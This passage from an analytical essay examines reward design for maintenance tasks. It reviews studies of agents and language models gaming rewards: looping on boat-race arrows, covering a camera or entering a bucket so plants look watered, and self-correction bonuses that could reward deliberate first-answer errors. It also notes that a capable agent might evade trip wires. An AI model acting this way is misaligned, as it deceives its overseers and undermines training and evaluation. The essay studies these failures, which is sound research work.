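Among the untrained models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck. In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved between the same two squares from step 36 onwards, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. But it averaged 12.7 net clockwise moves, about a lap and a half, so Çağatan and Zhao's description of it as never progressing around the circuit is too strong as a summary.

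They also call the behaviour of Qwen3-235B-Instruct a clear exploit, but the model was just playing badly. It lost 20 points, whereas successfully exploiting the arrows would have earned it up to 25.

The untrained models are weak evidence about incentives because their prompt described the moves but not the reward, so GPT-5-mini had no information that arrows were worth points. It may just have failed to keep track of its direction, since the prompt included only its last four steps. The prompt in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) does give the points for the same race, with an instruction to maximise them over 20 steps. But a model that followed those instructions perfectly could still step back and forth, since it would earn 10 points whether or not it did.

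Training gives the models an incentive even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a method in which a model plays several episodes from the same start and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring ones. All four models ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models had lost points before training and afterwards earned about 22, close to the maximum of 25, with a hidden score near 0. (The 14B run stopped before its results had fully settled.)

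This is the clearest case so far of language models learning to undo and redo something for reward, and the behavior developed during training. Why it developed is less clear. Çağatan and Zhao, who call the lap the globally optimal policy, blame a failure to explore, because the models found the nearest reward at once and never tried the lap. The models may well have explored too little, but a lap earns no more than the loop, so a model that had tried one would have gained nothing by switching.

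For the same reason, it isn't surprising that larger models did no better, or that adding a bonus for more varied output didn't change the result. The researchers tested their other attempted remedies, such as prompts that encourage exploration, in different worlds.

A small change to the points would make the boat race a better test. If laps earned slightly more than the loop and the models still stepped back and forth, they would be failing to explore. If the loop earned slightly more than laps and the models gave up laps they already knew how to complete, they would be responding to the incentive.

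### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A language model can also create a problem in its own answer. Suppose a model answers a question, is told there might be an error, and answers again. If it earns reward for improving its answer, it could gain by getting the first one wrong on purpose.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a good reason to reward improvement in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a model that could find and fix its own mistakes, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to give the best first answer it could and then leave that answer mostly unchanged.

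Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, each answer earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus:

α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the points for the two answers, and α is a number that the designer chooses. Kumar and colleagues set it to 10, which gives these totals:

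| First answer | Second answer | Points for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

A model that knows the right answer can earn 2 points by giving it twice, or 11 by giving a wrong answer first and then the right one, when α, the weight on improvement between the two answers, is 10. In general, the total is (1 + α)r₂ − (α − 1)r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers, so a right first answer lowers the total whenever α is above 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1.

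A deliberate error can earn the model more points on average than a right first answer, even if the model is unlikely to fix it. If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, a right first answer is worth 2 points. A deliberate error is worth 11 points times the chance of fixing it, which is more than 2 when that chance is above about 18 per cent.

Like the spiller, the model gets credit for the repair but loses nothing for the error. One remedy would be to also give α points for a right first answer. Two right answers would then total 12 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one would still total 11.

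However, SCoRe does not use this total to train the first answer. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues explain that they credited each answer only with its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. A right first answer therefore earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, whatever happens next. The bonus affects only how the model learns to write its second answer, so the model has no incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose.

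A higher discount factor could give the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If the model is sure to get its second answer right, a right first answer is worth 1 + γ and a wrong one is worth 11γ, so deliberate errors would earn more reward for any γ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, so a right first answer was still worth more (1.8 versus 1.6). In that experiment, the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged.

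The accuracy figures show no sign of deliberate errors. On 500 mathematics problems, the model's first answers were right 52.6 per cent of the time before training and 60.0 per cent afterwards, with or without the bonus. The bonus affected only the second answers, which were right 64.4 per cent of the time with it and 62.6 per cent without it.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, a difference of two problems, which is too small to mean much. But a model could make deliberate errors on some problems while improving on others, with little change in its average accuracy. A better test would be to look for problems that the model used to solve reliably and now gets wrong only on its first attempt.

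Anyone reusing the bonus would need to be careful about the credit rule. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a new version of SCoRe trained on two different models with the same bonus of 10, so the recipe is already in use beyond its original developers. If a designer combined that bonus with a method that credits both answers with the total reward, as GRPO does when it scores a whole episode, the model would have an incentive to get the first answer wrong.

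The penalty for moving away from the original model would hardly discourage this, because its weight in SCoRe's second stage is 0.01. If the original model got a question wrong one time in ten, the trained model could get it wrong every time for a penalty of about 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.02 points, and gain 9 points each time it then corrected itself.

### Rat tails and aircraft engines

The clearest example of agents creating a problem they were paid to fix comes from people. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a bounty for killing rats and accepted the tails as proof. The historian Michael Vann (2003) describes in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* how officials began to notice live rats without tails. People had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Inspectors also found people raising rats for the bounty.

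The bounty rewarded people both for letting rats go, which allowed the existing problem to continue, and for raising rats, which made it worse. The story doesn't show how common either practice was, because a tail from a farmed rat looks the same as any other. It is good evidence that people will create a problem for money, but it can't show how much the bounty changed the city's rat population.

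Airlines can pay for engine maintenance by the repair, under a time-and-materials contract, or by the hour of engine use, under a performance-based contract. Under the second, the maintenance firm earns money only while the engine is running. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared the two using data from a major engine manufacturer and estimated that reliability was 25 to 40 per cent higher under performance-based contracts. More frequent scheduled maintenance and better work at each visit could both have contributed.

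Payment per repair resembles event reward, and payment per hour of use resembles state reward, so the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. A firm that earns money from repairs has less reason to prevent the need for them, like the cleaning robot that leaves the window open. But the difference doesn't suggest that anyone damaged an engine in order to repair it.

The comparison is limited evidence even about prevention. Airlines choose their contracts, and those that pay by the hour may differ in other ways. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this, so the estimate depends on how well that correction worked. An engine maker also has to satisfy safety regulators and protect its reputation, so it has far less reason to sabotage its engines than a robot that only maximises a score has to spill things.

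### When a loop pays and when a learner finds it

An agent gains by making problems only if making and fixing one takes less time than waiting for one and fixing it. In the example room, a robot that takes L steps to make a mess and clean it up earns 0.8/L per step under event reward. An honest cycle averages 11 steps, so the robot earns more than the honest cleaner only if L is less than 11. If dust arrived once in 100 steps, the honest cycle would last 101 steps, and the robot could take up to 100 steps to make and clean up each mess and still earn more. The incentive to make problems is therefore strongest where real ones are rare. A fire crew paid only for putting out fires would gain more from arson in a town that had few fires.

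An agent can't exploit a loop that increases its reward until it finds that loop. If it chooses at random among four moves at each step, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of making a particular sequence of ten moves. Rewards along the way make a long sequence easier to learn. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points for each target, so it could improve its circle a little at a time. A robot that has to fetch dirt from another room gets no points until it has brought the dirt back and cleaned it up, so it could train for a long time without discovering that this earns points. This may partly explain why researchers have found clear cases of agents looping for reward but fewer of agents undoing and redoing their work, and why the undo-and-redo loops they have found are so short.

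An agent that makes no messes in training may therefore just be a poor learner. Leike and colleagues had to adjust their programs' settings quite a bit before either program maximised even the visible reward in these tiny worlds. With worse settings, the same programs might have looked safer.

An agent that can plan doesn't need to find the loop by accident. The people who raised rats in Hanoi only needed to know that the government was paying for tails. A language model that knows how it earns reward might be able to work out a similar scheme before trying any part of it. The boat-race experiments by Çağatan and Zhao don't test this, because the prompts didn't mention the points and the trained models needed only two moves to complete the loop.

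## Can agents learn from a reward for the state?

An agent has to find good behaviour, or a loop to exploit, before it can benefit from it. The honest cleaner's policy earns the most under state reward, but a learner starts without that policy and has to learn from its rewards alone. Those rewards may be a poor guide, because a robot in a clean room earns +1 per step whatever it is doing, even if someone else did the cleaning or no dust fell. Under event reward or drive-reduction reward, it earns points at the moment it cleans.

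### How much one choice matters

In the example room, this objection is weaker than it sounds. When the room is dirty, state reward and event reward both give an agent 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for waiting, so a learner gets the same immediate feedback from either reward. The two differ only when the room is clean.

An agent that looks far ahead has a different problem, because its current choice affects only a small part of the total reward it expects. Suppose the room is dirty, γ = 0.99, and the agent will behave like the honest cleaner from the next step on. It can clean now or wait one step.

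| Reward | Clean now | Wait one step first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | 89.0 | 88.1 | 0.9, or 1% |
| Event reward | 7.93 | 7.86 | 0.08, or 1% |
| −1 per dirty step | −11.0 | −11.9 | 0.9, or 8% |

Waiting earns nothing under either state reward or event reward and delays everything else by a step, so it always reduces the total by 1 per cent. Under both rewards, an agent whose estimates are off by more than about 1 per cent may therefore be unable to tell which choice is better.

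Penalising dirty steps makes the difference between the agent's choices stand out more, although it has the same best policy as rewarding clean ones. Many learning methods already make a similar correction by comparing the agent's reward with the reward it expected in that state, so a point it would have got anyway doesn't affect what it learns.

Other people's work is a bigger problem. Suppose that whenever the robot waits while the room is dirty, there is a 50 per cent chance that a janitor cleans it during that step. Under state reward, the robot earns 0.8 for cleaning and either 1 or 0 for waiting, depending on whether the janitor cleans. If it tries each once, it will conclude half the time that waiting is better. After ten tries at waiting, the chance of that mistake is about 1 per cent. Under event reward, waiting always earns 0, so one try of each is enough.

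This is partly because the state reward correctly reflects that the robot's work adds less with that janitor around. A robot that never cleans still averages 0.83 points per step, against 0.89 for one that always does. If the janitor cleaned nine times in ten, the robot would do slightly better to leave the dirt alone and save the effort. Under event reward, it would try to reach every mess before the janitor did.

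### When the mess is far away

Learning gets much harder when a repair takes many steps. Suppose the robot starts at the closed end of a corridor, ten steps from the mess, and at first moves forwards or backwards at random. It takes about 100 steps to reach the mess, and earns nothing on the way under either state reward or event reward.

The robot has to reach the mess more than once to learn the route. In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent estimates the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The first time the robot cleans up the mess, only its estimate for cleaning changes. On the next trip, its estimate for the last step of the walk changes, and so on back down the corridor. In the simplest version of Q-learning, the robot needs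 at least ten more trips before its estimate for the first step improves.

Shaping can give the robot useful information from its first step. If the potential is minus one-tenth of the distance to the mess, it is −1 at the start and 0 at the mess. With γ = 0.99, the robot earns about 0.11 points for its first step towards the mess and loses 0.09 if it then steps back. Like any potential-based shaping, these extra points leave the best policy unchanged.

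How much a potential helps depends on how well it matches the true value of each state. If the designer set each state's potential to the total that the best policy would earn from that state, the best action would earn 0 on average, and any other action would immediately lose the agent the points it would otherwise lose over time. In the example room, an agent that waited while the room was dirty would lose 0.89 points at once. The agent could then learn the best policy from immediate rewards alone. A designer who knew those totals would hardly need a learning agent, but a rough guess, such as one based on the distance to the mess, can still save the agent a lot of wandering.

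A designer can reward the right condition and still give the agent a reward that is easy to learn from. Drive-reduction reward does both, because it is a penalty for the deviation plus shaping.

### Hunger and thirst on a grid

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested how far the best reward for a learner can differ from the designer's measure of success. Their Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it has to keep going back for water.

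Singh and colleagues defined an agent's fitness as the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so thirst did not count directly. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 over a life of 75,000 steps. For each reward function, they tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result, so a poor score was not just the result of one bad setting.

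The best reward function gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents did very poorly with the most obvious reward, which was a positive number when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise. They did better when the designers could also choose the value for being hungry, and better still when the reward included a small penalty for thirst.

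Singh and colleagues suggest that the obvious reward failed because it has no negative values. Their agents initially estimated every action's value as close to zero. If an agent loses 0.05 points for every hungry step, each action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it tries those too. If a hungry step earns 0, an action that achieves nothing looks no worse than the rest, so the agent has little reason to explore. In an endless task, subtracting 0.05 points from every step doesn't change the best policy, but with γ = 0.99 it has the same effect on learning as starting with every estimate 5 points higher.

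For a maintenance task, this favours penalising each bad step over rewarding each good one. A designer who wants to keep the positive reward could get the same effect by giving the agent high initial estimates.

The agent did best when the reward was 0.04 points lower for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a thirst penalty of this kind, but only a fairly narrow range of penalties worked that well. With some of the other rewards, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but too little time eating.

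In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes that the agent had to open, and it had to eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so fitness stayed constant whatever the agent did. During that time, an agent rewarded only for fitness had no way to learn that opening boxes was useful. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. An agent with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of its life and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

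This is good evidence that rewarding a useful act can help a learner with limited time. With enough time in an unchanging world, Q-learning would find the best policy for the plain measure too. But neither experiment can separate state reward from event reward. The agent is free of hunger for only one step after each meal, so the number of steps without hunger equals the number of meals. The agent also can't gain by making itself hungry, because its hunger returns after that one step anyway.

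### Thirty experts write a reward

Most designers write a reward by hand and adjust it until the agent does well, rather than searching through thousands of rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to do this for the Hungry-Thirsty world. Each had an hour to choose a value for each of the four combinations, a learning method and its settings. The researchers paid each person $40, plus $10 to those who produced the ten best agents.

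The participants did not need to add anything to the plain measure, which gives 1 point for each step without hunger, because every learning method on offer could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards, and on average they tried about four different rewards.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards had a best policy that did as well as the intended one, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The world had at most 36 squares, yet 53 per cent of the experts wrote a reward that failed to describe the task in at least one layout.

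The experts usually went wrong by ranking the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and giving each a number to match. According to Booth and colleagues, 83 per cent of the experts reasoned this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the agent's best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible.

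Another expert's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these and −0.05 for being both. It worked when food and water were close together but not when they were far apart. A rough calculation shows why. After a drink, the agent has ten steps on average before it is thirsty again. If the food is nine steps away, it spends about six of those steps walking and four eating, then walks back thirsty. Going to eat therefore averages about 0.38 points per step, less than the 0.45 or so from staying at the water. If the food is three steps away, going to eat averages about 0.62.

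The same calculation helps explain the narrow range that Singh and colleagues found. In the larger grid, food and water can be 16 steps apart. If the best reward's other values stay the same, an agent there does better by staying at the water once the thirst penalty is above about 0.11 points. Moves sometimes fail in their world, which lengthens the trip and lowers the limit further.

These experts wrote rewards for a state that matters only as a means to something else. An agent that gets points for each step without thirst can collect them forever without eating. A shaping reward would avoid this if its potential were c when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The agent would then gain about c when it drinks and lose c when its thirst returns, so it would learn that drinking is useful but would gain nothing by staying at the water.

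The study also weakens the claim that agents learn badly from the plain measure. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 107 of the rewards that experts had written, using four learning methods. With two of the methods, PPO and A2C, the plain measure did better than any other reward. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the conditions were very different. These agents trained for a million steps (5,000 episodes of 200 steps), about 13 times as long as agents lived in the first experiment. PPO and A2C also compare each result with what the agent expected, while the earlier agents used plain Q-learning.

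How easy a reward is to learn from depends on the learner. In another experiment, Booth and colleagues gave Q-learning agents 0.1 points for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for anything else. The agents were free of hunger for about 24 per cent of their training with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only about 3 per cent with γ = 0.99. Across 5,196 reward functions, the rankings under these two discount factors were almost unrelated. A designer who tunes a reward until one agent learns quickly may have to start again after changing the learning method or its settings.

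### A simulated animal that learns to eat

The agents in these grid worlds can move a whole square with a single action, but the agent in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) first has to learn to walk. It is a simulated animal with four legs and eight motorised joints, in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. A neural network controls the joints 20 times per simulated second, based on the animal's posture, its nutrition and the nearest food.

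The animal needs two nutrients, each with a setpoint of 0. In the basic version, both fall by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raises the nutrient that matches its colour by 0.1. One ball makes up for about 670 steps of decline, or 33 seconds. If either nutrient goes above 1 or below −1, the animal dies. Its reward is 100 times the decrease in the squared distance from the setpoints, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

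Suppose the animal is 0.2 short of blue and has exactly enough red. Eating a blue ball reduces the squared distance from 0.04 to 0.01, so the animal immediately earns 3 points. If it had enough of both, it would lose 1 point for eating the same ball. A matching penalty for the deviation itself would be much less noticeable. With γ = 0.99, the penalty would fall from 0.04 points per step to 0.01 after the meal. The animal would have to connect this gain of 0.03 points per step with a ball it ate some time earlier, while also learning to use its legs.

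The factor of 100 may also matter, because for γ = 0.99 it is exactly the multiplier that makes a repair worth the effort to a patient drive-reduction agent.

Training took up to 87 days of simulated time, in 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each. The animals learned to walk to food and, in the basic version, to choose whichever colour they lacked. Yoshida and colleagues then changed how the body used its nutrients. In one version, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, and the animals ate only when they were short of both. In another, the level of one nutrient never changed, so only the other mattered. When the researchers fed the trained animals unbalanced food, each version produced a different pattern of overeating and undereating that biologists had already seen in locusts.

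A designer can also control which deviations an agent tolerates. The researchers gave errors in blue up to 16 times the weight of errors in red, and the animals let their red level drift further from its setpoint. The designer of a household robot that has to balance its battery against its temperature would need to choose weights in a similar way.

The animals' learned behavior could also fail when the food changed. During training, blue balls contained only the blue nutrient. In the tests, every ball had the same mix, and the researchers switched off learning. When the mix was mostly red, animals that were short of blue kept eating blue balls and took in far too much red. Even when a reward correctly measures the deviation, an agent learns what reduced it in training and may keep doing that after it stops working. In some of the tests, many animals died before the end, and the intake figures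 include only the survivors.

### Reducing the deviation or penalising it

The nutrition study used only one kind of reward, so it can't show whether another would have worked as well. The closest thing to a direct test is an earlier paper, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021). It compared homeostatic rewards from previous studies, using agents that also had to control their own bodies, and found that rewards based on the change in the drive did best.

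This fits the argument about learning speed. By Keramati and Gutkin's proof, a penalty for the deviation and a reward for reducing it have the same best policy, as long as the right multiplier is used where effort matters. If one still does better in practice, it is probably because the agent learns more easily from it. Without the multiplier, a difference in performance could just reflect the size of the rewards relative to the penalties for effort.

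Agents can also do well with a penalty for the deviation. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that have several needs and minimise the sum of their deviations and the effort of moving. They learned to forage, and planned ahead when resources were scarce. But they did not have to work out which step had helped, because the researchers calculated the best policy directly in the simplest worlds and used an evolutionary algorithm in the larger ones. Such an algorithm tries many versions of a neural network and keeps the ones that do well. It can judge each version by its total score over a whole run, so it matters much less whether the reward arrives at the moment of the repair.

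### Language models and setpoints

A designer can tell a language model the target, so the model does not have to discover it from rewards, but the model still has to keep to it. People often assume that language models are safer than reinforcement-learning agents in this respect, because they predict text and do not persistently pursue a score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this assumption by giving language models simple control tasks that lasted for many steps. The models had to hold one quantity at a target in some tasks, hold several at once in others, and balance goals with no upper limit in the rest.

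The models failed systematically, in ways that resembled a runaway optimiser, an agent that pushes one quantity ever higher at the expense of everything else. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up research, describes models that had several goals, or a goal with a limit, and collapsed into maximising a single one. The models went wrong at different points in a run, but usually followed a similar pattern afterwards.

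Food and temperature can go past their targets. A model that keeps adding food after reaching the target is behaving as if it earned a point for every helping, which is event reward. The example room cannot reveal this failure, because a floor cannot be too clean.

The tests measure whether a model can keep to a target, not whether training with a state reward would teach it to. A model that is only following an instruction may lose track of it over a long run, but an agent in training would lose reward each time it drifted from the target.

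Even a rare failure matters in a task that never ends. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of getting permanently stuck in a pattern that takes it off target. It has a 90 per cent chance of passing a ten-step test, but only a 37 per cent chance of still being on target after 100 steps, and almost none after 1,000.

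## What goes wrong when the state is rewarded

An agent can maintain the target state indefinitely in ways its designer would never accept. The example room allows few of these, because the reward depends on the room's true condition and the robot can do little except wait, spill and clean. A real robot could cover its camera to hide a mess or lock the door to keep people out, and the people in the building care about more than the floor. Event reward has some of the same problems and makes a few of them worse.

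### Closed eyes and covered messes

A designer who wants to reward a clean office usually has to reward what a sensor shows. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot perceives the office only imperfectly, so it may earn more reward by impairing its perception than by cleaning. It could close its eyes, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones.

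An agent that maximises reward will cover a mess instead of cleaning it if covering gets even slightly more reward. Suppose the robot can throw a cloth over the dirt in one step, with an effort penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.2, and its camera shows a covered mess as clean floor. New dust still shows on top of the cloth, so the cycle is as long as before. Under state reward, the robot then averages 9.95/11, or 0.905 points per step, against 0.891 for honest cleaning. It will therefore cover the dirt every time, and the room will stay dirty.

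Under event reward, if the robot earns a point whenever a mess disappears from its camera's view, it can repeatedly cover a mess with the cloth and uncover it, for 0.95/2 = 0.475 points per step. It could also blink. Event reward can avoid this failure with a measure that doesn't depend on what the robot sees, such as the weight of the bag of dirt. But weighing the bag gives the robot a reason to bring in dirt, and other easy measures have similar flaws. In another of Amodei and colleagues' examples, a designer rewards a robot for using bleach because its success usually goes with how much bleach it uses, so the robot pours bleach down the drain.

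Amodei and colleagues also note that rewarding the true state always has the same effect as some reward based only on the robot's actions and observations. In the example room, if the robot closes its eyes when the room is clean and does nothing, the probability that the room is still clean is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. If the robot's reward at each step is this probability, closing its eyes and idling earns 9 points in total, while looking and cleaning earns 0.89 points per step forever. This reward is easy to calculate because the room has one source of dirt with a fixed probability, but Amodei and colleagues say that such a reward is often too complicated to use in practice.

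Occasional inspections take less work than constant ones. Suppose the camera determines the reward, but the designer inspects a random one in 100 steps and subtracts 20 points if the floor is dirty while the camera shows it clean. A robot that covers its camera and idles then averages 0.80 points per step, less than one that cleans the floor. Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about robots that learn from a reliable but infrequent evaluation. Hiding a mess under the rug might please the people in the office, but it wouldn't improve the robot's evaluation. The designer still needs an inspection that the robot can't fool.

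### A bucket in the tomato garden

Leike and colleagues built a maintenance task to test this kind of cheating, following a suggestion by Toby Ord. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. At each step, the agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered, while a hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered.

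The agent can earn more reward in the bucket than by watering the plants. If ten plants stood in a ring and the agent walked round it without stopping, about 88 per cent of them would be wet on average. In the bucket, the agent earns the reward for 100 per cent and doesn't have to learn a route.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, the same two programs as in the boat race. Both learned to earn high reward by changing what they saw, and did badly on the hidden score. This is better evidence about incentives than the boat race, because cheating earned more than honest work here, while in the boat race it earned only as much.

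Çağatan and Zhao also put their four untrained language models in the garden, with these average scores:

| Model | Score for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The more reward a model earned, the worse it did at watering the plants. The reward and the watering score differ only while the agent is in the bucket, so Qwen3-235B-Instruct almost certainly never entered it, and the other three models did. Çağatan and Zhao say that the large gaps between the two scores for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observations.

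The results don't support much more than that. As in the boat race, the prompt didn't mention the points, so the models may have gone to the bucket only because it was an unusual symbol. Qwen3-235B-Thinking similarly mistook a square that could switch it off for an object to collect in another of the worlds. Çağatan and Zhao didn't include the garden in their training experiments, so they didn't test whether a language model that learned from the points would settle in the bucket. It seems likely, since the models they trained on the boat race all settled on the nearest reward.

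Leike and colleagues concede that the test can seem unfair. An agent that learns only from how the plants look can't know whether the bucket is a cheat or an ingenious solution. Turning on a sprinkler, for example, would be an excellent solution, like closing the window in the example room. To tell a cheat from a real solution, the agent needs information about the plants that doesn't come through the bucket.

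A 2017 paper by Everitt and others proposes decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a person at the garden gate could report that the plants are dry whenever the agent is in the bucket. With enough of these reports, the agent could learn that its own view from the bucket is wrong. Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest combining several measures of reward, though they warn that one trick may affect them all. A cloth over a mess, for instance, would hide it from a second camera as easily as from the first.

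A designer could also leave a bucket in the garden on purpose and stop any agent that uses it. Amodei and colleagues call this a trip wire. It would catch A2C and Rainbow, but a more capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in a less obvious way.

### Keeping people off the floor

If people bring in all the dirt on their shoes, a robot under state reward can lock the door and earn 1 point at every step without ever having to clean. Better measurement doesn't prevent this, because the floor really is clean. With a discount factor of 0.99, locking the door is worth about 10.9 points to the robot, as much as the effort of 54 cleanings.

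It gains most where people use the room most:

| Chance of dirt per step | Average with the door open | Gain per step from locking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Amodei and colleagues met the same problem while looking for ways to stop robots from causing damage. They considered penalising an agent for the distance between the present state and the one it started in, but rejected this because the agent would also resist every other source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. If a room starts clean, this penalty is the same as losing a point for every time step the room is dirty, which is the state reward minus a constant. Rewarding the state therefore gives a robot as much reason to resist visitors as to resist dust, when the designer wanted it to resist the dust.

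They next suggest comparing the state of the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Dust and visitors would then be part of the baseline, and a locked door would count against the robot. They note that doing nothing is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive.

Leike and colleagues point out that the comparison works badly when doing nothing has an undesirable result. This difficulty is more serious for maintenance, since a room that nobody cleans gets dirty and stays dirty. Suppose the robot loses w points for every step on which the room's condition differs from that of the neglected room. In the long run, it loses these points on every clean step, so the honest cleaner averages (9.8 − 10w)/11. Once w is above 0.98, the robot does better to stop cleaning.

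An agent might also achieve its goal and then restore the outcome that doing nothing would have produced. A cleaning robot, for example, might clean up dirt and then put it back. If the robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning, it keeps its point even after it puts the dirt back.

The designer could instead penalise the robot only for locking the door. In the example room, any penalty above about 0.11 points per locked step is enough. But, as with the fines for spilling, the designer would need another penalty if the robot left a wet-floor sign in the doorway instead.

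Event reward gives the robot a reason to let people in, because it earns points by cleaning up their dirt. It also gives the robot a reason to keep out the janitor, who cleans up messes that it could have earned points for. Drive-reduction reward, like state reward, gives the robot a reason to lock people out, but the incentive is weaker because there is no multiplier. With γ = 0.99 and a room that starts clean, locking the door is worth only about 1.9 points, because that is all the honest cleaner stands to lose.

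### Endless small corrections

A floor in the example room is either clean or dirty, but most regulated quantities vary continuously, so an agent can always find some small deviation to correct. Suppose a room loses 0.1 degrees per step, and a heater can return it to the setpoint in one step. The agent loses 1 point per step for each degree of deviation. If heating takes no effort, the agent scores highest by heating the room at every step.

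A tolerance band is a range around the setpoint within which deviations don't count. With a band of half a degree, the agent loses nothing for the first five steps after heating, so it can wait until the sixth step to heat again. But if heating takes no effort, heating at every step also earns 0, so an agent that learned to do that would have no reason to stop.

An effort penalty gives it one. These are the best heating schedules:

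| | No effort penalty | Penalty of 0.2 for heating |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance band | Every step | Every second step |
| Band of half a degree | Any interval up to six steps | Every sixth step |

The band lets the designer use a small penalty and still get prompt action when the temperature matters. Without the band, a penalty large enough to stop the agent from correcting deviations of tenths of a degree would also make it slower to correct larger ones. The drawback in this case is that the room averages a quarter of a degree below the setpoint, which few people would notice.

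Event reward makes excessive correction worse. A heater that earns a point for every correction, however small, scores highest by making one at every step, which nets 0.8 points each time. If it earns points only for bringing the room back inside the band, it has an incentive to let the temperature drift out. It would then heat at every seventh step, or open a window so the temperature leaves the band sooner.

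### Filling the cauldron

An agent may also keep working after the condition is satisfied, to become more certain of it. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that Mickey writes a program that scores the broom on whether the cauldron is full and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. The score has a fixed maximum, but the broom is never completely certain that the cauldron is full, so its expected score stays below that maximum. If the probability is 99.9 per cent and the broom has spare resources, it will use them to raise the probability further, for example by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

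Soares contrasts this with a program that gives the broom a point for every bucket it pours in, which would clearly encourage it to overfill the cauldron. That program uses event reward, so state reward is better in this case. But a fixed maximum limits only how much the agent can gain, not how much of other people's water, floor space and patience it uses up to get the last tenth of a per cent.

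A tolerance band solves only part of this problem. If Mickey accepts any water level within two centimetres of the brim, the broom stops flooding the room, because an overflowing cauldron is outside the band. But the broom can still be uncertain whether the level is inside the band, or will be tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep measuring, or to guard the cauldron against anyone who might knock it over.

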